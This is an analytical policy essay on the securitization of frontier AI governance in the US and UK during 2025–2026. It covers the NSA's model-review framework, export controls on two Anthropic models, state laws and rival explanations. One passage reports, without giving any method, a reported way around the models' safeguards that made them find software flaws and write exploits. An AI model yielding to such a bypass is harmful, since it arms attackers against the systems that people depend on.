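Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers in January 2025, and California's SB 53 brought back a version of it a year later. California's version is more open because the public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, though Biden's gave the government more detail about models still in training. The states have also kept the subject in front of legislators and judges, where the public can follow the argument.

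But states cannot do the most sensitive parts of the work. They have no right to see the results of classified tests, including the cyber assessments that Trump ordered in Executive Order 14409. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to handle national security, and that the federal government will take the lead when a model raises serious concerns. They also criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing what companies report about their internal use of AI, because federal agencies may need that information most.

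SB 53 does not regulate military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect national security. If the Pentagon bought a special version of a model under a contract that prohibited the developer from describing it, California would probably have to accept the lack of disclosure. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons was therefore largely outside the scope of state AI law.

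State law works best on the companies' commercial and internal activities, which include most frontier development. California has an advantage because many leading developers are based there and its courts can compel them to hand over evidence. Bonta has also asked for an injunction. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it secures and monitors its tests, whereas the main penalty under SB 53 is a fine.

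## Who now decides whether a frontier model may be released?

Under Biden, federal officials let companies decide whether to release their models. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but it doesn't let anyone block a model's release. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a central role in reviewing new models, and ten days later his commerce secretary used export controls against two Anthropic models.

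Power over releases is the most demanding test of whether the changes of 2024 and 2025 had any practical effect. A developer loses customers when a release is delayed, and a competitor may take the lead, while renaming a testing body does the developer no harm.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

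1. ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

A bank, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had anything as good.

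The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting others in the Pentagon, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The lead agencies must consult NIST, which houses CAISI, on the design of the system, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies that advise the director on which models are covered. In NSM-25, by contrast, Biden had put NIST's institute in charge of voluntary testing before release and given the NSA only the classified cyber tests.

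The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. That choice is stronger evidence of securitization, on the test of authority, than the 2025 renaming of US AISI. But the transfer of authority is incomplete, because the Treasury and CISA are civilian agencies and CAISI kept its own testing agreements with five developers. The order's definition also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks.

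Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the 30 days, not quite accurately, as a chance to fix vulnerabilities before a model's public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so on paper, a developer and the government could restrict it to those partners indefinitely.

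### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The order was a response to Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic thought Mythos was so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected technology companies and banks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but did not get the same scrutiny. Officials were therefore already deciding who could use one company's model, without any published rule.

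The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned him that morning. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system, slow releases, and be easy for a later administration to make compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier models, also lobbied Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer"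 feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who thought the main reason was simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. As in the dispute over state laws, he used competition with China as an argument for less government control. But some of his supporters wanted more control. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

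According to WIRED, Wiles revived the order with help from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Trump signed it in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the May draft: the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, and NIST's advice now had to go through the commerce secretary.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and the voluntary basis, and reports that he pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. But *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an identical clause from the leaked May draft, which was also voluntary. Sacks may have won the clause and the voluntary basis in earlier negotiations. His phone call seems to have gained him little more than the 60 days, and BGR's Sean Cooksey,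 formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war".

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to them, including its own employees in the US. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

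According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* names Amazon as the apparent source of the warning. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. UK AISI's tests suggest that such weaknesses are common, but a jailbreak matters more when the model is highly capable at hacking.

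Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that certain exports need a licence. The department sends these letters fairly often to control chip sales to China. This one relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw several problems:

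- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

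Harvard Law Review adds that the department could not easily have put the models on its ordinary list of controlled items, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden rule that Trump's officials had abandoned in May 2025. Without that clearer legal tool, Trump's commerce secretary had to stretch others a year later.

The letter is among the strongest evidence of securitization by exceptional legal powers, because Lutnick used a security law in a new way without asking Congress. It is harder to place on the test of authority, because the civilian Commerce Department forced the models off the market and the NSA did not issue the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global (2026)).

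The restrictions did not last long, and in the meantime the government had asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
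| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

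The audience was divided. Anthropic complied at once, but an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick that this "significant new application" of export controls raised questions for the whole industry. Lutnick may have avoided a ruling on whether the controls were legal by withdrawing them so soon.

OpenAI received a request, not an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everybody. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. That seems very likely, although OpenAI also had its own reason to cooperate, because it wanted a say in how the government would handle later releases.

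### A framework that only its participants can read

The lead agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reports that these three, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that officials did not intend to publish the framework.

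Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official accepted this distinction but added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would review it, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

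The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This protects smaller developers and researchers from delays, but it leaves a gap, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The gap may be tolerable while open models remain several months behind closed ones, because thirty days with the best closed model would give defenders a head start on attackers who have to wait for an open equivalent.

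The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. A big developer could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers, and hackers could target the federal systems that hold details of the models. The order also depends on money Congress has already approved, so its funding is weak evidence of securitization.

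Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that, because of the secrecy, companies outside the briefings might not join the voluntary scheme because they know too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that only big companies have read the rules, and that a coalition from the left and right wants them published.

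The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the matter under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is better evidence on the test of secrecy than the classified threshold is. Publishing the exact hacking tests might help developers evade them or show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for trusted partners.

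In August the NSA's deputy director sought access to "all" AI models, not just the covered ones, but did not disclose which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access for America's allies is less certain. In May an industry source wondered whether early access for the US government would stop companies from sharing models with allied testers, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing models with UK AISI. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an unanswered question.

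### Licensing in effect?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and tells companies when they may launch, all without a law from Congress. Trump's critics on the right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "de facto" involuntary licensing and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

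That complaint identifies how this arrangement is worse than an ordinary licensing system. A drug company knows which trials it has to run and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas Anthropic learned that the government objected to Fable 5 only after releasing it. The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It gives no evidence that officials have done so, but the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic makes the worry reasonable.

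The main reply is that the scheme is voluntary and the danger is real. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that courts would quickly stop a compulsory system with no basis in statute. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They also thought that officials would still intervene without a settled process, but through back channels and in a panic. Mayer Brown finds support in the public record for the department's concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

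The reply is convincing about the danger, but less so about consent. Frazier and Rozenshtein hoped that an orderly process would prevent overreach, yet Lutnick acted ten days after Trump signed the order creating one. His letter imposed a licence requirement, though on exports and not release. Section 3(c) of the order doesn't prevent another such letter, because it limits only what that section authorises. A developer that declines the 30-day review therefore has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next.

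Officials lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 after 12, so they did not keep either model from the public for long. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer releasing a covered model without the review and facing no consequences. Outsiders might not notice such a release, because the threshold is classified and the government has not published a list of participants.

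The changes of 2024 and 2025 only partly explain who now decides on releases. The NSA's role under NSM-25 made it an obvious choice in 2026, but the renaming of US AISI, the Pentagon contracts and the Intel stake gave nobody power over releases. What authority Lutnick had came from a 2018 export law, and he used it because of what the new models could do.

### The White House accord and its auditors

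On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

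The accord brings in auditors from outside both the companies and the security agencies, a small move away from securitization. But the companies will hire them, and an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason not to be too harsh. The deadlines also mean that auditors are supposed to be in place before there are minimum standards to audit against. The compulsory audits in Illinois's law are a firmer version of the same idea.

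An auditor of internal controls might find that a company ignores its own safety procedures, but the commitments announced so far do not let the auditor delay a release or overrule the NSA on which models are covered. They also do not restore CAISI's leading role.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes going further. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The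 NIST proposal would return more authority to civilians than the other, and officials could carry it out without revealing anything about how the NSA tests a model.

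## What else could explain these changes?

The NSA's new role and the export controls on Anthropic's models look like securitization, but many of the earlier steps have simpler explanations. A government might rename a testing institute because it dislikes regulation, or take shares in a chipmaker because it wants the profits. Each of the four explanations below predicts something that securitization does not.

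| Explanation | What it predicts | What securitization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | Officials stop talking about safety, and nothing replaces the rules they remove | Security agencies gain new controls |
| State capitalism | The government relaxes a restriction in return for money or shares | The government keeps dangerous products from rivals, whatever a company offers |
| Institutional survival | Offices adopt security language to keep their funding under a new government, but their work stays the same | The work changes, or the people in charge of it do |
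| Justified response | Controls follow a real increase in danger and end when it passes | Controls depend on whether people accept a claim of threat, and may outlast the danger |

Justified response is only partly a rival, because a threat can be real and a government can securitize AI for good reasons.

### Deregulation, with security as the reason

Deregulation explains most of Trump's AI policy in 2025. He revoked Biden's reporting requirement and tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and no federal safety rules replaced what he removed.

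International statements changed in a similar way. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the 2025 AI statement by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The leaders mainly worried about strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct asking developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit AI's risks to elections. That pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

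In the G7 statement, prosperity took the place of safety, which counts against securitization. NATO's 2025 plan for new technology comes closer to securitization. It describes a race to adopt the technology and accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" in order to win.

Kraus also shows that the G7 was enthusiastic about AI between 2016 and 2018, so the cautious years after ChatGPT may have been the exception. He wrote in August 2025, before California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws, but he listed other state laws among the exceptions to the trend.

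The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the US government had come to treat supporting the AI industry as the alternative to regulating it. It saw early signs of this under Biden, who used NSM-25 to recast a pilot scheme for public AI research resources as a project for national competitiveness. It noted an exception under Trump, who continued the government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta.

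Deregulation is hardest to separate from securitization when officials give security as their reason for removing rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety rules because they believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than the rules would. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three things are true:

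- A short burst of speed gives a country a lead that lasts.
- Rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed releases take away.

He rejects all three. On the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the US had about ten times as much computing power for AI. CAISI's later estimate, that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind in spring 2026, suggests that such scores can understate the gap. Still, eight months is a short lead to give up in return for permanent safety rules.

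Abiri's evidence on the second point is weaker. He argues that good rules can help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. On the third point, he argues that deregulation would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

He finds a narrower version of the same bargain in China. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require advance licences for all generative AI services, but kept its security assessments and strict content rules.

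The Regulation Sacrifice starts with a securitizing move, since officials say that the nation will lose a vital contest unless they act. But they then ask for less government control, which requires no emergency powers. Deregulation and securitization therefore explain Trump's campaign against state AI laws about equally well. The companies' part in the campaign makes deregulation a slightly better explanation. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the White House in March 2025 that state rules could undermine national security, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want fewer of them.

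Deregulation would not lead us to expect the controls of 2026, though it may have contributed to them. Just Security argues that a government that declines to regulate the most powerful AI companies still depends on them. When Anthropic released a model that worried officials, they had no ordinary rule governing releases, so the commerce secretary used export law.

### State capitalism

State capitalism is a better explanation than securitization for the Intel stake and for the government's share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In both cases officials gave up something that served security (the factory milestones, or an export restriction) in exchange for shares or money.

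A profit motive can't explain the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which earned the government nothing. It also fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic poorly, because the Pentagon wanted to control how it used Claude and never asked for a share of the profits. Profit and security explain the government's stake in MP Materials about equally well, since a rare-earth mine can make money and also supply metals for missiles.

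Britain is investing in AI companies too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in promising British AI companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said of the wider package that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". He is making a security argument, but for a policy that is fairly ordinary help for industry.

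### Institutional survival

US AISI had good reason to worry about its future in early 2025. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported in February that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, which would have gutted the institute. According to Axios, it narrowly escaped the worst cuts. Four months later it had a new name and much the same testing work, which is roughly what we would expect if the institute were trying to survive.

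Some lawmakers had already wanted to rename the agency. Axios (2025) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, planned to reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. By June 2026, Roll Call reported, he preferred the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Two explanations fit this change equally well. "Security" may have become the best word for protecting a small agency's budget, or Obernolte may have been responding to models that had become much better at hacking.

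Survival has two problems as an explanation for the renamings. Politicians announced both new names, and there is no public evidence that either institute's staff had asked for one. The American name also used the language of industry, "standards and innovation", although the companies that defended US AISI that spring had appealed to national security. Survival does not explain Intel, the Pentagon contracts or the release rules, where no office was trying to avoid closure.

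### Justified response

The 2026 controls are the strongest evidence for this explanation. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Trump signed his order on frontier models in June. The export controls that followed covered only two models and lasted 18 days.

People outside both governments were also alarmed. The Dutch research organisation TNO's *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026) said that Mythos could be a turning point for cybersecurity, although the paper relied on Anthropic's own account of what the model could do. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could come from victims getting better at recognising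 AI in an attack, but it is a large rise for a single month.

The changes in 2025 are harder to explain as a justified response to growing risks from AI. Models were improving quickly that year too, but renaming a testing institute doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack. The Pentagon also began its campaign against Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because Claude had become more dangerous.

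Justified response and securitization fit the 30-day review of new models equally well, partly because the first is about why the government acted and the second is about how it now decides. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats Trump's order and the export controls together as the clearest signs yet that frontier AI is being securitized. In its view, they moved the question of who may use these models out of open politics. A real danger could explain the review without showing that officials had to keep its rules unpublished.

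### Leicht's case against securitization

In early 2025, many people in AI policy expected security agencies to take charge of AI development soon. In March, Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that this was far from certain. He places technologies on a scale from the Manhattan Project to microelectronics, and counts AI as more securitized when decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. His definition is close to the test of authority and leaves out the audience.

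Much of Leicht's evidence was about what had not happened. The US government's AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring major researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian matters. Leicht thought a president who wanted to securitize AI would hardly have missed such an easy chance to claim a military success.

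Leicht also saw reasons for this to continue. AI models earn money as commercial products, so private investors were already paying for progress, and competition gave companies a reason to keep improving their models. Taking over the industry would be expensive. The "tech right", the part of Trump's coalition that cared most about AI, wanted the government to spend less and leave technology companies alone. Leicht accepted that an external shock could outweigh these reasons.

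The economic half of his argument has mostly held up. The Pentagon's awards that summer were still tiny compared with its budget, and companies still develop frontier models mainly for private customers.

The political half of Leicht's argument has held up less well. The tech right delayed and weakened Trump's order on frontier models, but he signed it anyway. Leicht also assumed that securitization would be expensive, because he was thinking of data centres, training runs and stakes in AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. That was true in 2026, when the Commerce Department took two models off the market with a letter, at almost no cost to the government.

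By the summer of 2026 Leicht had changed his mind, and in *Locked Down* he accepts that securitization will go ahead, because the state is powerful and the risks are real. He describes a ratchet in which officials overreach, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the new control remains. The export controls on Fable 5 fit this description, since officials withdrew them but kept the review of new models. Leicht also offers CAISI as a counterexample, which he thinks came back from its "deathbed" because it was good at its job.

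In 2025 he had called securitization irreversible. That was too strong, because the US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption within a decade. *Locked Down* reasonably responds that encryption was very hard to contain, while AI depends on large data centres and chips that a government can control.

Leicht also claimed in 2025 that predictions of securitization help to cause it. He listed several groups with a reason to make such predictions. Leading developers could use close ties to the government and high security standards to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors wanted sales. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer. Other people, he argued, then rewrite their proposals to fit the future that everybody seems to expect. His joking example was renaming a safety institute, which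 Peter Kyle had done in Britain a month earlier.

This is plausible for the language of 2025, when AI companies cited national security to defend US AISI. It is less convincing for 2026, because Leicht's later account attributes the main decisions to officials frightened by events, such as the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had heard small banks' worries about cyberattacks. By Leicht's earlier reasoning, *Locked Down* might encourage the securitization it predicts. He seems aware of this risk, because he declines to spell out the most aggressive versions.

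### Comparing the US and the UK

The US and UK are a rough natural experiment because both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other, and their policies then diverged.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| New name in 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
| Politics at the time | A new president hostile to his predecessor's AI policy | A new government that had kept its predecessor's institute |
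| Money for the institute | About $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Main steps in 2026 | The NSA decides which models need review, and the Commerce Department uses export controls | The prime minister creates a cabinet committee on AI and proposes international standards |

The new names were a poor guide to what the governments would do. The US went further towards securitization than Britain, although only Britain chose the word "security".

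Institutional survival can't explain both renamings, because only the American institute faced mass dismissals. Diplomacy may better explain the British one. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who want to calm relations with Trump may hesitate to promote AI policies that differ from his.

Deregulation could explain the US budget but not the UK's. The UK's extra £120 million is roughly ten times CAISI's annual funding, though it may cover several years. HM Treasury also announced £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. A government that had stopped caring about the dangers of AI would not spend like this. But Britain has funded this safety work while putting off binding rules for AI developers.

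The institutes also differ in standing. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026. Four months later, Burnham read passages from UK AISI's letter aloud to Parliament's committee and credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute.

Both governments were worried about the same models in 2026, so a justified response to those models can explain why they acted at about the same time, but not why they acted so differently. The US gave an intelligence agency the leading role and didn't publish its framework, while Burnham relied on a civilian institute and published the institute's warning. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he also wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks.

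The comparison is flawed because American companies make most of the models that worry both governments, so only American officials can delay a release. Burnham's milder approach may reflect Britain's lack of power as much as his principles. The inspection clause in his government's cyber security bill suggests that the government wants more power.

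## Do these events support regulating AI early through civilian bodies?

During the scare over Mythos in 2026, Britain relied on a civilian institute, while the US turned to the NSA and export law. This may seem to show that governments should build up civilian oversight before a crisis, as some AI safety advocates had argued for years, partly in reply to critics who say safety rules give the state too much power.

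*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay in favour of open-source AI, argued that rules made in the name of "safety" could centralise power and undo societies' gains since the Enlightenment. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a similar view in August 2026, writing that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, and Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

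Safety advocates reply that a government with no regulator will still intervene, but later and in a panic. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation". The eighteen months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the case at greater length. They oppose strict rules for now, but want governments to spend heavily on expertise, reporting and testing, because these take years to build and an unprepared government is likely to act harshly or incompetently.

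Applied to security agencies, the argument has four premises:

1. States will not leave powerful AI alone.
2. Without capable civilian institutions, they will act through security agencies in a crisis.
3. Control by security agencies is more secret than civilian regulation, and harder to reverse.
4. Civilian rules adopted early make that kind of control less likely.

If all four are true, even people who fear state power have a reason to support civilian rules now.

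### Will states leave powerful AI alone?

The US events do not support early regulation through civilian bodies. Trump disliked regulation and revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day, yet less than 18 months later his commerce secretary forced two models off the market. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, had predicted that officials would want control over very advanced AI and that existing laws, including export laws, would let them take it. *Soft Nationalization* also predicted that government control would grow through a series of smaller measures, with full nationalisation as a last resort.

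However, it is safe to predict that states will intervene, but not how much control they will want. Intervention could mean anything from a phone call to a state takeover. Trump's officials soon let Fable 5 back on the market, and Britain still had no law on frontier models in December 2026.

### Who acts in a crisis?

When Amazon worried about Fable 5's safeguards, it went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take its models down. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, said things felt "very ad hoc".

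This was the hurried response that safety advocates had feared, but security agencies did not lead it. Bessent and Howard Lutnick ran civilian departments, although they acted on security grounds.

The US also had a civilian testing body, CAISI, which played little part in the decision. Safety advocates can answer that CAISI was too weak to count, since it had no power over releases and very little money. That is fair, but it makes the premise almost impossible to refute, because anyone can call a civilian body too weak after officials have ignored it. A counterexample would be a regulator with plenty of money, staff and legal powers that security officials pushed aside anyway, but neither country had one.

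Even a strong civilian regulator would lack some of the necessary knowledge. The NSA knows a lot about how hostile states attack American systems, and the NNSA keeps the nuclear secrets. Winter and Bullock, who want a bigger role for CAISI, accept that some government institutions know more than almost any company about protecting secrets from foreign spies. This is a good reason for security agencies to test for certain dangers, but not for them to decide everything, since skill at hacking is not much help in judging whether a model would deceive its developer.

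### Is control by security agencies more secret and harder to reverse?

The evidence on secrecy mostly supports the premise. In September the White House still had not released its framework for reviewing models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). California's SB 53, by contrast, is public. Civilian bodies also keep secrets. UK AISI has kept its findings on biology secret, and Winter and Bullock want developers to report sensitive details privately to the federal government. But the public can at least read the rules that a civilian regulator applies.

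The claim about reversal is less convincing. Lutnick withdrew his export controls after 18 days, whereas a federal law might last for decades. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023 and warn that Congress would therefore probably never undo a broad ban on state AI laws. For the same reason, Congress would probably never undo a badly designed licensing law.

Leicht offers a better reason to worry. Classified information strengthens the agencies that hold it, because they can say that only they know enough to judge a model, and nobody outside can check. Control by security agencies may therefore be harder to challenge than civilian regulation, though not necessarily harder to reverse. Brief controls can also have lasting effects. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government began studying how losing access to American models would affect the country,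 partly because of the Fable 5 episode.

### Would earlier civilian rules have helped?

This is the weakest part of the argument. Both countries set up civilian institutes early, but that did not protect the institutes from politicians with different aims, and both governments had redirected them by the middle of 2025.

Building regulatory capacity early might make heavy-handed control easier. Winter and Bullock address the worry that regulators who have new powers will look for reasons to use them. They deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how a government can abuse such powers. They prefer measures that are harder to misuse, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and better hiring.

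The main reply is that the two institutes had little basis in statute. Officials created them and could change them with a press release, so what happened to them is weak evidence about regulation passed by a legislature. Biden's reporting duty was similarly weak because it depended on an executive order. The rule did not survive, even though Winter and Bullock estimate that the permanent version would have required only about five companies to send one email every few months.

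State laws such as SB 53 have so far survived the same president's attempts to override them. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it did not prevent the export controls of June 2026.

A law like SB 53 probably could not have prevented these events. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, defends SB 1047 and the RAISE Act by pointing out that under these bills companies, not regulators, choose which precautions to take. That is a good answer to the charge that such laws concentrate power. But an official who fears that a model could break into banks will probably want more than the precautions its developer chooses.

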